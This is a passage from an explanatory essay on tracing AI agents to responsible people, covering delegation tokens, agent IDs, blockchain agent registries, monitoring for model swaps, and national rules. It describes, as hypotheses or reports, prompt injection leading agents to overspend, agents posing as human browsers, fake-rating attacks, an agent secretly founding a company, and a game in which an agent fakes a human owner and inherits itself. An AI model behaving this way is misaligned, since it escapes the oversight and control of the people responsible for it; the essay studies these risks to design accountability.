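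1. Ruth logs in to an identity provider, a company that vouches for its users.
2. She registers her program there under an identifier.
3. She signs a permission, called a delegation token, that lets the program spend up to $20 per picture at this library until 31 December.
4. The program presents the permission and its identifier to the library.
5. The library checks the signatures, the date and the price, and makes sure that Ruth hasn't cancelled the permission. Then it charges the card she has stored there.
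6. The library logs the sale along with the permission.
7. The story turns out to be false, and the shopkeeper finds out where the photo came from. A court orders the library to hand over its log and the identity provider to name the account holder.

Ruth could instead give the program her card number and tell it to stick to a budget, but a malicious web page might trick it into overspending. Under this scheme the library enforces the limit, so the limit holds even if somebody tricks the program. South and colleagues want the limits in a precise form that ordinary software can check, because an AI model may misread an instruction like "don't share sensitive data". A model could draft these rules from Ruth's plain-English instructions for her to approve. If she had to give approval too often, she would probably start clicking "yes" without reading.

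Gong lists the facts a market needs about an agent's payment, including who authorised it, what limits applied and whether the seller delivered. The library's log would record all of that, but not whether Ruth had read the story or even knew the program was buying a photo that day. This may not matter much to the shopkeeper, who mainly needs to know whom to sue.

The name an agent is traced to is only as reliable as the first identity check. South and colleagues would accept an ordinary email account for that check, but if Ruth had opened hers under an invented name, the court would get the invented name. A bank that had seen her passport would be a more reliable source.

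The trail can also lead to the wrong person. A thief who copied the program's key could shop in Ruth's name, much as a thief used the bZx developer's key. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, warn of false accusations against people who lack the money or expertise to show that the identity system failed. They advise investigators not to treat an agent's ID as conclusive evidence.

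### What an identifier proves

Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly a single chat session, because the same model can behave very differently from one session to the next. The ID could also include information such as which company runs the system and what incidents it has been involved in. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the plane's maintenance history.

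An identifier may show only that the same agent has returned, just as a café's loyalty card can show that you have bought nine coffees without giving your name. Even this requires a signature, since anyone can copy a string of characters. The reader of an ID has to know that nobody altered it on the way, that its stated author wrote it and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Existing technology can help with all three. The reader also has to trust the author, a problem Chan and colleagues leave aside.

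An agent's ID could help police trace it to a person. In one example, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates several sub-agents at different AI companies to make them. Each sub-agent's ID names the company that runs it and links back to the original agent. The phone company records the IDs with the calls. When victims complain, the police get a warrant for the AI companies' logs and follow the links to the user.

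Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the scammer anyway by tracing internet addresses, so in this case the IDs would mainly save time. A scammer could also use an AI company that doesn't issue IDs, or run the agents at home. The phone company could then refuse to connect agents without an ID.

### When agents hire agents

Ruth's program might also pass the search for a photo to another agent, which passes part of it to a third. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, would require services to check the whole chain of permissions. No agent could grant more permission than it received. If Ruth let her program spend $20, it could let the second agent spend $18 but not $25.

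Nobody can yet reliably tie an agent to a person over a long chain of delegation. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung reviewed about 80 sources in *AI Identity* (April 2026) and reported that no deployed protocol could prove which human had authorised an action at the third or fourth step. This is partly because no widely used format records the whole chain, and partly because services describe permissions in different words. If one service calls Ruth's permission "buy images" and the next calls it "media access", a computer can't easily tell whether the second is broader.

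Certificates help people find out whose key made a signature. An issuer confirms that a key belongs to, say, the picture library, and browsers rely on such certificates whenever they connect securely to a website. A certificate doesn't show that its holder is honest. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also points out that agent IDs would inherit the known security weaknesses of certificate issuers.

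Many agents come with a weaker form of identification. Under a Google protocol that lets agents find one another, each agent publishes an "agent card" listing its skills and how to contact it. The publisher can sign the card, but Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party checks the contents, so a dishonest operator can publish false information.

### A register that anyone can join

ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. It is meant to help agents decide whether to do business with other agents they have never dealt with. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three registries. One gives each agent a numbered entry pointing to a description of what the agent offers, another collects customer ratings, and the third is for independent checks of an agent's work.

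An entry proves that somebody controls a particular blockchain address, but not who, because anyone can register without giving a name. The entry is also a token that its holder can sell, and the ratings are attached to the agent's number, so a swindler could buy a well-reviewed agent and exploit its reputation. The contract does clear the old payment address when an entry is transferred, which stops customers from paying the previous owner by mistake.

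Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 agent registrations made on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. Most were placeholders. Only roughly 7% of the agents had a valid description that listed a service (3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). The address that first received a registration often belonged to a platform, not an operator. For example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 registrations and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

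The ratings were worse. Owners aren't allowed to rate their own agents, but they can get around this by rating from a second address. The researchers flagged 73.5% of the reviewers on Ethereum and 90.6% of those on Base as coordinated fakes. Faking a rating typically cost five or six cents on Ethereum and less than a cent on the other two chains.

A single rating can also wreck an average, because the standard sets practically no limit on its size. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker who wants the average to be t needs to submit one rating of

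v = (n + 1)t − nm

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. The standard's text warns against using raw averages, and users are supposed to choose which reviewers to count, but no system for identifying good reviewers existed yet.

The third registry might have been the most useful, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed version in operation. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves it out for a similar reason.

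An enclave's certificate could independently verify which program is running, but it doesn't identify who started the program or detect a hijacking. Otsuka and colleagues point out that if a malicious web page has planted instructions in an agent, the enclave will run the agent anyway, because nobody has altered the code.

| Part | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier with a signature | The same agent, or someone with its key, has returned | Who runs it |
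| Signed permission | An account holder allowed the agent to do certain things | Whether the account is in a real name |
| Certificate | An issuer vouches that a key belongs to a certain company or website | Whether the holder is honest and the issuer careful |
| ERC-8004 entry | Somebody controls the entry | Who that is, and whether the agent works |
| Enclave proof | The stated program is running | Who started it, and what it will do next |

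Only the signed permission points towards a person, and only if someone has checked that person's identity.

### How many agents identify themselves?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents of 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Seven published a fixed name and a range of internet addresses so that websites could recognise them. Six disguised themselves as ordinary browsers. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from. For 21 of the 30, the index found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

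These figures are a year old, and the researchers read documents instead of testing the agents, so some products may do better or worse than they appear. The index covers popular products, not agents like MJ Rathbun that individuals set up for themselves. Even a signed request from ChatGPT Agent identifies only the product, so a victim would still have to ask OpenAI which user had sent it.

Websites can block agents that identify themselves, which gives developers a reason to disguise them. Browser Use, a product in the index, advertises that it gets past bot detection and browses "like a human". Amazon threatened to sue Perplexity because its Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent. Identification therefore has to come with some benefit. Chan and colleagues suggest letting agents that show an ID skip the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and slowing down agents that don't.

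When a company's agents share an access key, the log shows which company acted but not which agent. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. The survey comes from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents' connections and benefits if the problem looks serious. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) write in *Who Governs the Machine?* that most organisations don't know who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm.

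Technical standards are not far along either. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, drafts and regulations and judged only one ready for use. That one identifies running programs but doesn't cover what they are allowed to do. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that more engineering alone will close the gaps, which include how to verify an agent's intent and how to detect copies that share one identity.

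The most comprehensive draft reviewed in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), known as AIMS, would tie an agent's credentials to its human or corporate owner. In April, the draft's security section still read "TODO Security". The paper reports that by 16 August no working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's standards, had adopted the draft.

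### Tying the model, the behaviour and the owner together

A valid identity doesn't help much if somebody has secretly replaced the agent behind it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme called ABCD to address this. It combines a fingerprint of the AI model (A, for algorithmic), a record of the agent's behaviour (B), a cryptographic key (C) and a signed delegation from an owner (D).

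In one example, Alice owns a trading bot and lets it make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. The bot usually responds in about 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds. The system raises an alarm if the response time differs from the usual by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. When the response time reaches 280 milliseconds, Alice gets a warning that someone may have swapped the model.

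The model is secret, so outsiders can't check it against the published fingerprint. The scheme relies instead on the bot's behaviour, which gives only statistical evidence of a swap. A replacement that responded in 230 milliseconds would pass this test, while a slow network could set off a false alarm. Monitoring more kinds of behaviour would catch more swaps, but it would also show competitors more about how the bot trades.

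Alice then cancels the bot's permission while a $50,000 trade is pending. Trades this large have to wait 64 blocks, about 13 minutes, and a cancellation takes about 20 blocks to become final. To stop the trade, she therefore has to cancel within the first 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes. She can do this if she is at her desk when the warning arrives, but not if she is asleep.

Ramil and colleagues say that their scheme solves attribution but not enforcement, because it can prove who is liable but cannot make them pay. Even the claim about attribution is too strong. The scheme links the bot to Alice's key, and the researchers accept that owners may use pseudonyms. Unless somebody has checked who holds the key, a victim learns only that two keys are linked.

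### Who should know the name?

Somebody therefore has to know the operator's real name, but it doesn't have to be public. One option is to publish it. Another is escrow, in which an identity provider or bank keeps the name and releases it only under set conditions, such as a court order. A third is a personhood credential, which proves that its holder is a real human without revealing which one.

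In outline, the issuer of a personhood credential checks that Ruth is a real person who doesn't already have one, then gives her one. When a website asks whether she has one, her software responds with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website can give her a different pseudonym and still recognise her when she returns. If she misbehaves, the website can ban her, and she can't come back under a new name.

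| | Public naming | Name in escrow | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the picture library learns | Ruth's name | A pseudonym | That a real person is behind the agent |
| Can the shopkeeper sue? | Yes | Yes, after a court order | No, unless someone also holds the name |
| Can one person pose as thousands? | Harder, if someone checks the names | Harder, if the provider checks | No, unless others lend or sell their credentials |
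| What can go wrong | Harassment | A leak, or a government that abuses its access | Harm with nobody to pay for it |

Publicly naming operators is the quickest way for victims to identify who runs an agent, but it exposes operators to anyone with a grudge. If names had been public, the witch hunt that Scott Shambaugh wanted to avoid could have started within minutes, and its target might have been someone whose key a thief had copied.

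Personhood credentials would suit ERC-8004's ratings well, because the problem there is one person posing as hundreds of reviewers, and nobody needs to know a reviewer's name. But they don't identify the person responsible for an agent, so the shopkeeper wouldn't know whom to collect damages from.

Escrow fits the proposal best. Chan and colleagues suggest something similar, that only government authorities might be allowed to see a user's identity. The keeper of the names would be an obvious target for hackers, and an overreaching government could order it to reveal anyone's name. Splitting each name between two organisations, so that neither could read it alone, would protect against a leak at one of them, but it would protect against a government only if at least one organisation were beyond that government's reach.

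Pseudonyms can also make people easier to track. Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to cookies, which let advertisers follow people from site to site. If Ruth's agent used the same ID at a pharmacy, a bookshop and a political site, the three sites could combine their records and perhaps work out who she was. Her identity provider might also see all three visits, since it helps check the agent's permissions. South and colleagues describe an alternative in which the agent carries signed credentials and shows each site only the facts that site needs. Otsuka and colleagues add that hiding the contents of credentials doesn't hide when and where an agent used them. They know of no system that keeps logs detailed enough for an investigator without also making people easy to track.

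### Anonymous speech and the power to issue identities

Escrow may protect the dissident with a banned archive quite well if a foreign company holds her name and ignores her government's orders. But if her government runs the identity system, escrow is no better for her than publishing her name.

Tracing someone through their internet address or payments takes effort in each case, which discourages the authorities from doing it without a good reason. A database that links every agent to a name would make it almost as easy to look up ten thousand people as one. This weakens the argument, available to supporters of traceability, that agent IDs would add little because most people online are already traceable.

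They can also reply that the rule would cover only agents, and the dissident could still publish her archive by hand. But a website that demands ID from agents has to tell them apart from people. As agents get better at imitating humans, the only reliable way may be to make every visitor prove they are human. A rule about software would then end anonymous access for people as well, unless they could use something like a personhood credential. This is probably the best argument for developing such credentials, even though they can't identify anyone for a court.

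Whoever issues the identities would also gain a lot of power. If shops and hosts deal only with identified agents, an issuer can shut a person out of much of the economy by cancelling one credential. It might do so by mistake, under political pressure or to favour its own products. Otsuka and colleagues expect strict rules to hurt hobbyists and small organisations most, because they have no staff to manage credentials. Some would keep running agents in places nobody monitors, so the rules would produce some of the untraceable agents they were supposed to prevent.

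Chan and colleagues suggest learning from Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues the certificates websites need for secure connections. A similar service could issue IDs to people who run their own agents. Several competing issuers and a right of appeal would also help, though issuers might compete by doing fewer checks.

Tying an agent to a person improves accountability most when the agent can hurt strangers, and reduces privacy most when it reads or publishes. Chan and colleagues would start with IDs for agents that make large payments or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. Escrow seems reasonable for large payments and for contacting people. It would probably cover a newsletter that takes subscriptions, since the payment company could hold Ruth's name.

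It would not necessarily cover MJ Rathbun, which took no payments and published its attack on a free blog. GitHub could ask for a personhood credential, which would let it keep out the operator's next agent as well. But the credential would not reveal the operator's name, so Shambaugh would still have nobody to sue. To give him that name, the rules would have to require one from everybody who publishes with an agent's help, including dissidents.

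## Which rules already demand a responsible person?

The court cases described earlier mostly began after somebody had lost money. Some rules call for a responsible person before an agent or smart contract has harmed anyone. The older rules concern blockchains and finance, where regulators have spent years dealing with projects that claim nobody runs them. The rules for AI agents are newer and mostly voluntary.

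### Malta makes the project choose someone

In June 2018, Malta's parliament passed a law that lets blockchain projects ask the state to certify their technology. A new government body, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, audits an applicant's smart contracts and checks that the applicant has a registered agent and a technical administrator (Holland & Knight, 2018). An organisation can apply "with or without legal personality", so a DAO might qualify without first becoming a company.

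The technical administrator must be able to intervene if the software causes users serious losses or seriously breaks the law. This is stricter than only requiring a named person, and Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts couldn't have met it. But the technical administrator doesn't run the organisation. The Parliament of Malta's *Innovative Technology Services and Arrangements Act* (2018) defines an ordinary "administrator" as someone who has representative and fiduciary functions (fiduciary means legally bound to act in the organisation's interest), and explicitly excludes technical administrators.

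Malta certifies a DAO project only if it names an administrator, so Malta doesn't have to work out who is really in charge. But a project may choose not to seek certification, which Chambers and Partners notes is voluntary, although another regulator, such as Malta's financial authority, may require it. The law also treats technical administration as a service that firms can sell, so one firm could do the job for many projects and know little about any of them.

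### Looking for whoever is in control

Most regulators have to find the responsible person themselves, because they can't wait for a project to nominate one. In December 2023, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate the world's securities markets, published advice on decentralised finance (DeFi). DeFi services, such as bZx, use smart contracts for lending, trading and similar activities. IOSCO tells regulators to identify the "Responsible Persons" behind each service, including anyone who controls it or has sufficient influence over it.

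Under this advice, a regulator should look at who can change the code, who holds the users' money, who votes, who promotes the service and who profits from it, and should give little weight to how the project describes itself. Founders, developers and large investors may all qualify as a Responsible Person, and a project may have more than one.

IOSCO also points out that even if ten thousand token holders vote for a change, somebody with the right access and skills still has to write the code and put it into effect. If a project gives that job to an AI system, regulators could consider whoever deployed the system, so an operator couldn't count on escaping the rules by letting an agent rewrite the contract.

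IOSCO's term is broader than "responsible person" as used here, because it can cover a DAO itself. A regulator could therefore win a case against a DAO, as happened with Ooki DAO, without making any member personally liable.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering. The standards require businesses that exchange, transfer or look after cryptocurrency for other people to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) explains how to apply the standards when a service has no obvious owner. Like IOSCO, FATF looks for control or sufficient influence over the service, and it lists many signs of such control or influence.

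Suppose a company builds a lending service called Harbour and hands it over to a DAO. The tokens are spread over 10,000 wallets, but 80 of them hold most of the votes. Any three of five developers can together replace the code. A small firm runs the website and takes a fee on every loan. Mia, the token holder from earlier who never votes, owns 50 Harbour tokens.

The five developers are probably controllers, since they can change the service. The owners of the 80 wallets may be too, and FATF warns that several wallets can belong to one person. The website firm would probably also be a controller because it decides how most customers reach the loans and earns money from them, though FATF leaves countries some room to differ. Mia is almost certainly not a controller. FATF looks for people who derive significant economic benefit from a service, but excludes gains spread widely among token holders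 who have no influence. The judge in the bZx case, by contrast, was willing to treat any token holder as a partner.

Now suppose the developers destroy their upgrade key and the 80 large holders sell their tokens to thousands of small holders. If nobody has control or sufficient influence any longer, FATF calls the service "truly decentralised" and accepts that its standards don't apply to it, though they may still apply to the firm that runs the website. In a middle category of services, somebody plainly has control but hides behind blockchain addresses. The standards cover these services, but a supervisor who has tried all reasonable ways to identify the controllers and failed may have to treat the service as unregulated in practice.

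This test gives developers a reason to give up the power to change or pause a contract, since having that power can make them responsible for it. Yet Harbour's customers might be much safer if someone could pause the contract during a theft. FATF partly addresses this by saying that emergency powers kept for safety, and openly disclosed, don't necessarily amount to control. Malta's approach avoids the problem for projects that apply, because they can't be certified without somebody who can step in.

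For services with no controller, FATF says the regulated businesses around them, such as exchanges and the issuers of digital dollars, should assess the risks. In its announcement of the report, FATF (2026) adds that these businesses should not deal with a DeFi service if they can't meet the standards while doing so.

Few countries have put any of this into practice. Of the 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's survey, 26 had assessed the risks of DeFi, and 132 had not identified any service on their territory that the standards cover. Four had introduced licensing or registration requirements, and two had licensed or registered a service. In its announcement, FATF says that 132 jurisdictions had not implemented the standards for DeFi at all, which is a stronger claim, apparently based on the same figure.

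The job may be smaller than it appears from these figures. FATF estimates that the 20 largest DeFi services account for more than 70% of activity, so a few capable regulators could cover much of the market. Bermuda has licensed one service, DerivaDex, on a trial basis with at most 1,000 active users. The authorities there know who governs it, and an outside provider checks its customers' identities. But DerivaDex asked for the licence, so we can learn little from it about how to deal with projects whose operators would rather stay hidden.

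### Singapore and China

Singapore has some of the clearest guidance on AI agents. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced it in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Under the framework, organisations should limit what their agents can do and decide in advance which steps need a human's approval. The ministry also warns that people come to trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while.

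The regulator IMDA, which wrote the framework, suggests managing agents' identities so that organisations can trace what each agent did. According to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, each identity should be linked to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Only the second option specifies a person. A link to a supervising agent leaves open who is responsible for that agent, and people in a linked department may each assume that someone else is watching.

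That matters less to outsiders, who can hold the whole organisation to account. The law firm Bird & Bird points out in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that the framework is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

China is planning digital identities for agents on a larger scale. Three government bodies issued guidelines on agents in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Geopolitechs reports that the guidelines discuss platforms for registering agents, digital identities, and ways for agents to declare what they can do. The newsletter describes this as planning for an internet on which AI systems deal directly with one another.

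A national standard for connecting agents followed in June. It gives agents what Cao (2026) calls digital ID cards in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, and is partly meant to make businesses more willing to adopt agents. According to a Russian report by Darth Sahara (2026), *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа*, the standard covers everything from registering an agent and issuing its credentials to its use of outside services.

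An ID card for an agent doesn't necessarily name its owner. In November, 20 Chinese organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a pact with eight commitments, which include ways to verify agents. None of the commitments listed in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) explicitly requires an identified person behind each agent.

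China has a binding identification rule for a different kind of AI. Digital Policy Alert records that measures on humanlike AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, include a requirement to identify users. With this information, a company can know who is talking to its chatbot, which could worry dissidents. The rule doesn't help someone who has been harmed by an agent find out who runs it.

### Europe and the United States

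The EU's AI Act is binding and divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. The provider of such a system must put its name and contact address on the product or in the accompanying documents, and must usually register the system in an EU database. A provider outside the EU has to appoint a representative inside it. The deployer must assign trained people to oversee the system and give them the authority to do so.

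Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

An agent isn't high-risk just because it acts by itself, so many agents fall outside the strictest rules. The Act's duties for deployers also don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. MJ Rathbun's operator, who called the project a social experiment, might have qualified for that exemption in Europe.

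Europeans are still arguing about whether the Act is enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, after the withdrawal of a proposed AI liability directive.

Another EU law, the Data Act, directly addresses unstoppable code, but only in smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. Suppose a farmer agrees to share data from her tractor with a repair company, and a smart contract releases the data each time the company pays. Since September 2025, the contract's seller has had to make sure that somebody can stop or interrupt it, and sign a declaration that it meets the law's requirements. If there is no seller, these duties fall on whoever deploys such contracts for others as a business. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the rule as part of a plan to simplify digital law.

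The United States has so far concentrated on technical standards. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could identify their AI agents and control what they are allowed to do. The paper was a request for comments on a possible project. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, but they can matter a great deal if large customers refuse to buy software that doesn't follow them.

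Britain may go further by adopting a statutory code on agents. According to Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, the regulator that said in October that autonomy was no excuse has also asked for evidence to help it write the code.

### Registers that don't exist yet

Estonia has come closer than most countries to a public register of agents and their owners. In *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (September 2026), Liina Vahtras, the country's economy and industry minister, called for a registration framework to close what she saw as an accountability gap. The government had a draft by October.

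Under Estonia's draft, a person could register an "agent code" for software that acts on their behalf, as Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports. A shared register would link the code to the person, so the authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. The first plan would have let people and companies register several agents each. The government has since limited this to one agent per person and left companies out for now.

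Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, responded with 11 pages of objections. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous if adopted as written. One of its managers, Arne Ansper, said that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. He wanted agents to prove their identity and sign documents as reliably as Estonians do with their ID cards. Otherwise, someone who gave an agent broad powers over their affairs would have weaker security than before. By the deadline, no ministry had approved the draft.

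Ansper's objection is good, but it is more about how to build the register than whether to have one. The limit of one agent per person may be a bigger problem. Someone who uses one agent for email and another for shopping could register only one of them, and most of the agents that can do serious damage probably belong to companies.

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, has made the broader case for registering autonomous agents. She thinks debates about AI focus too much on the content of the rules and too little on the legal machinery needed to apply them. A company already has to register before it can do business as a company, and the register gives courts an address for legal papers. Hadfield would create a similar system for agents, so that people dealing with an agent could find out who is behind it.

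Company registers work partly because registering brings benefits, such as limited liability and the ability to own property, but an agent can trade without either. To make people register their agents, the law would probably have to penalise operators who don't, or stop hosts and payment companies from serving unregistered agents.

### Would any of these rules reach the newsletter?

| Rule or proposal | Who has to be identified | To whom | Which systems | Binding? | Penalty |
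|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta's 2018 law | A technical administrator and a registered agent | The state authority | Technology whose makers seek certification | Only for applicants | No certificate |
| IOSCO's advice | Anyone with control or sufficient influence | Securities regulators | DeFi services that resemble regulated finance | No | Depends on national law |
| FATF's standards | Anyone with control or sufficient influence | Financial supervisors | DeFi services that handle other people's assets | Through national law | Depends on national law |
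| Singapore's framework | A user, department or supervising agent | The organisation itself | Agents that organisations deploy | No | None of its own |
| China's guidelines and standard | The agent, and perhaps its owner | Other agents and services, perhaps a register | Agents that connect to others | Mostly guidance | Depends on later rules |
| EU AI Act | The provider | Users and an EU database | High-risk AI | Yes, in stages | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
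| EU Data Act | The seller or deployer | Public authorities | Smart contracts for sharing data | Yes, though the Commission proposed repeal | Set by each country |
| NIST's project | Agents and those who authorise them | The organisation | Mainly organisations' own agents | No | None |
| Estonia's draft | The person an agent acts for | A shared register | One agent per person at first | Not yet law | None reported |
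| Hadfield's proposal | Whoever is behind the agent | A public register | Autonomous agents | Not yet law | Still to be decided |

Suppose Ruth's newsletter has lost all record of her. The financial rules don't apply to it, because it sells news and moves only its own money. But if it exchanges ether for dollars, the exchange it uses is a regulated business that has to know its customers and might freeze the account if nobody can answer its questions. The Data Act doesn't apply either, since an ordinary subscription isn't an agreement to share data. Singapore's and NIST's guidance is for organisations, and no organisation is left to follow it.

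The AI Act comes closer. Anyone who professionally publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that an AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. Ruth could therefore have either labelled her stories or reviewed them and taken editorial responsibility. Once she is gone, the program can keep adding the label, but the shopkeeper can't learn from it whom to sue.

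Malta's law would have helped if Ruth had volunteered for it and her program had qualified. The shopkeeper could then have written to the technical administrator, who might have been able to stop the newsletter even after its owner disappeared. Estonia's register would have preserved Ruth's name, so the authorities could have found her or her heirs. Both would have worked only if Ruth had acted before the record was lost, and neither would have forced her to.

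A compulsory register would work better if entries expired. If each registration lasted a year and hosts had to switch off agents whose registration had lapsed, a newsletter that lost its owner could run for at most another year. It would run for six months on average if owners were equally likely to disappear at any point in the year. But the program that runs the newsletter could fill in an online renewal form as easily as Ruth could, so renewal would have to require something only she could do, such as signing with her ID card. She would also have to keep the card's PIN away from the program.

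## What can be done about an agent with no responsible person?

A register whose entries expire would expose an agent whose owner has stopped responding, but someone would still have to decide what to do with the agent. The options depend partly on why it has no owner.

### How agents lose their owners

Ruth might die without telling anyone about her newsletter. If she only loses the keys, she may want to correct a story but can no longer give the program instructions. A DAO can become inactive even while all its members are alive and healthy. If a fund needs four signatures out of seven and four members lose interest, the other three can't change or stop anything. Hu and Fangting point out that a blockchain doesn't record any of these events.

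An agent can also start other agents. Ruth's program might launch a second newsletter for the next town, pay for its server and leave her name off it. A straw owner is harder to notice than a missing one, because the register looks complete until somebody tries to contact the person listed. Some people deliberately cut the link between themselves and their agents, to avoid taxes and lawsuits or because they like the idea of an agent that nobody controls.

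An agent may change once nobody is watching it. The newsletter picks stories partly by how long readers spend on them, so it might gradually fill with scandal. Ruth could have noticed and changed the settings. Without her, the program keeps whatever brings in subscriptions. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral", like domestic animals that have gone wild. A feral agent can do harm without malfunctioning, just as free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States because they hunt well. So far the evidence that agents drift like this is thin and comes mainly from Spore.fun, whose agents developed different outlooks after exposure to social media.

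### An exercise in inheritance

The obvious remedy for an owner's death is an heir. To test it, Hu and Fangting wrote their imaginary standard of 2035 as a game between designers, who try to keep a human attached to every agent, and attackers, who try to defeat them. They played both sides themselves, with language models helping to generate the moves. The game has six stages:

1. A woman sets an agent to work, and it sends her the profits every Friday. She owns it only in the sense that she holds the key.
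2. She dies. The attackers don't have to do anything, because the agent goes on trading. Her family has a death certificate, a will and a court order, but no address to serve them to.
3. The designers require every agent to have a human owner, who can name an heir. A registry records deaths, and the heir can then claim the agent. If no heir does, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a commons that the community governs.
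4. The attackers turn to the death registry. They bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take her agents, or they suppress the news of a real death and keep collecting the profits. They could also kill an owner, since her death now triggers the transfer of something valuable.
5. The designers demand several independent witnesses with money at stake, a waiting period, and a chance for the owner to prove she is alive. They also check more strictly that owners and heirs are human, for instance with biometric scans.
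6. An agent supplies its own owner. It buys proofs of personhood on a grey market, hires people to sit for the scans, and names a wallet that it controls as its heir. When the real owner dies, the agent inherits itself, and the register shows a verified human who doesn't exist.

The people who sat for the scans needn't know what they were helping with. Hu and Fangting take this idea from a paper by Joshua Krook about an agent that commits a crime by hiring people for jobs that look harmless, so that none of them knows enough to be guilty.

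The designers could always respond with a stricter check, but that wouldn't necessarily stop agents from faking owners. The more an agent can do once it has a verified human owner, the more a fake owner is worth. In a hypothetical case, a verified owner is worth $500 to an agent and a fake costs $300, so the agent gains $200 by faking. A stricter check might raise the cost of a fake to $2,000. If banks and shops then trust verified owners more, so that having one is worth $5,000, the gain from faking rises to $3,000. But if having one is worth only $1,500, the stricter check works because a fake costs more than it is worth.

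So Hu and Fangting have shown that stronger checks can be self-defeating, but not that they have to be. In their story, the value of a fake owner always exceeds its price because they assume that agents will learn to pass any test of being human. A yearly in-person appearance before an official might be quite expensive to keep faking.

Fiction is good at exposing loopholes. No real agents or victims were needed to notice that a contract which pays out on someone's death gives others a reason to kill her, and anyone designing a real inheritance system should now plan for that. But a story ends where its authors choose, and it doesn't establish how often people would exploit a loophole, what it would cost them or whether the police would catch them.

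Part of the idea already exists in ERC-7878, an Ethereum standard that lets people record a will for their tokens and name executors, who pass the tokens on after an announced death and a waiting period. Unlike tokens, an agent continues to do business while the heirs settle the estate. Hu and Fangting leave open whether an heir could refuse an agent, which seems important, since an heir might not want one that is about to be sued. They also accept that nobody could force an agent's maker to adopt the standard.

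### Finders keepers

Fagan would use much older rules to find a new owner for an ownerless agent. He starts from a tax concern that Tyler Cowen raised in a 2023 Bloomberg column. Cowen suggests that if agents create other agents without instructions, nobody owns the new ones and their income may go untaxed. People would then have a reason to "renounce ownership" of an agent while still using its services.

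Untaxed agents could also undercut everyone else. Take two identical services that prepare tax returns, each at a cost of $40 per return. The first has an owner, who charges $50 and pays a 20% tax on the $10 profit, which leaves $8. The ownerless service can charge $48 and still keep $8. If customers don't care who owns the service, it takes the business. (These are invented prices, but the tax-filing example is Fagan's.)

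Cowen thinks it would be a mistake to leave such agents untaxed. Fagan agrees about the danger but rejects the premise that nobody owns them. He imagines a company, Parent, Inc., with a program that searches patents for missing inventions that could connect existing ones. Parent tells the program to make a profit. Without telling anyone at Parent, the program keeps some of its discoveries, founds a company called Orphan, Inc. and sells medical diagnostic software based on them. (The law would first have to allow a company with no people in it.)

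Fagan would give all of Orphan, Inc. to Parent under the rule of accession, by which the owner of one thing also owns whatever is closely enough connected to it, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The rule is easy to apply when the connection is obvious, and it encourages companies to build useful programs because they keep what the programs produce. If the software had misdiagnosed patients, Parent might be less willing to claim Orphan, Inc. Fagan notes that courts could hold Parent strictly liable, so that it couldn't keep the profits without also being responsible for the harm.

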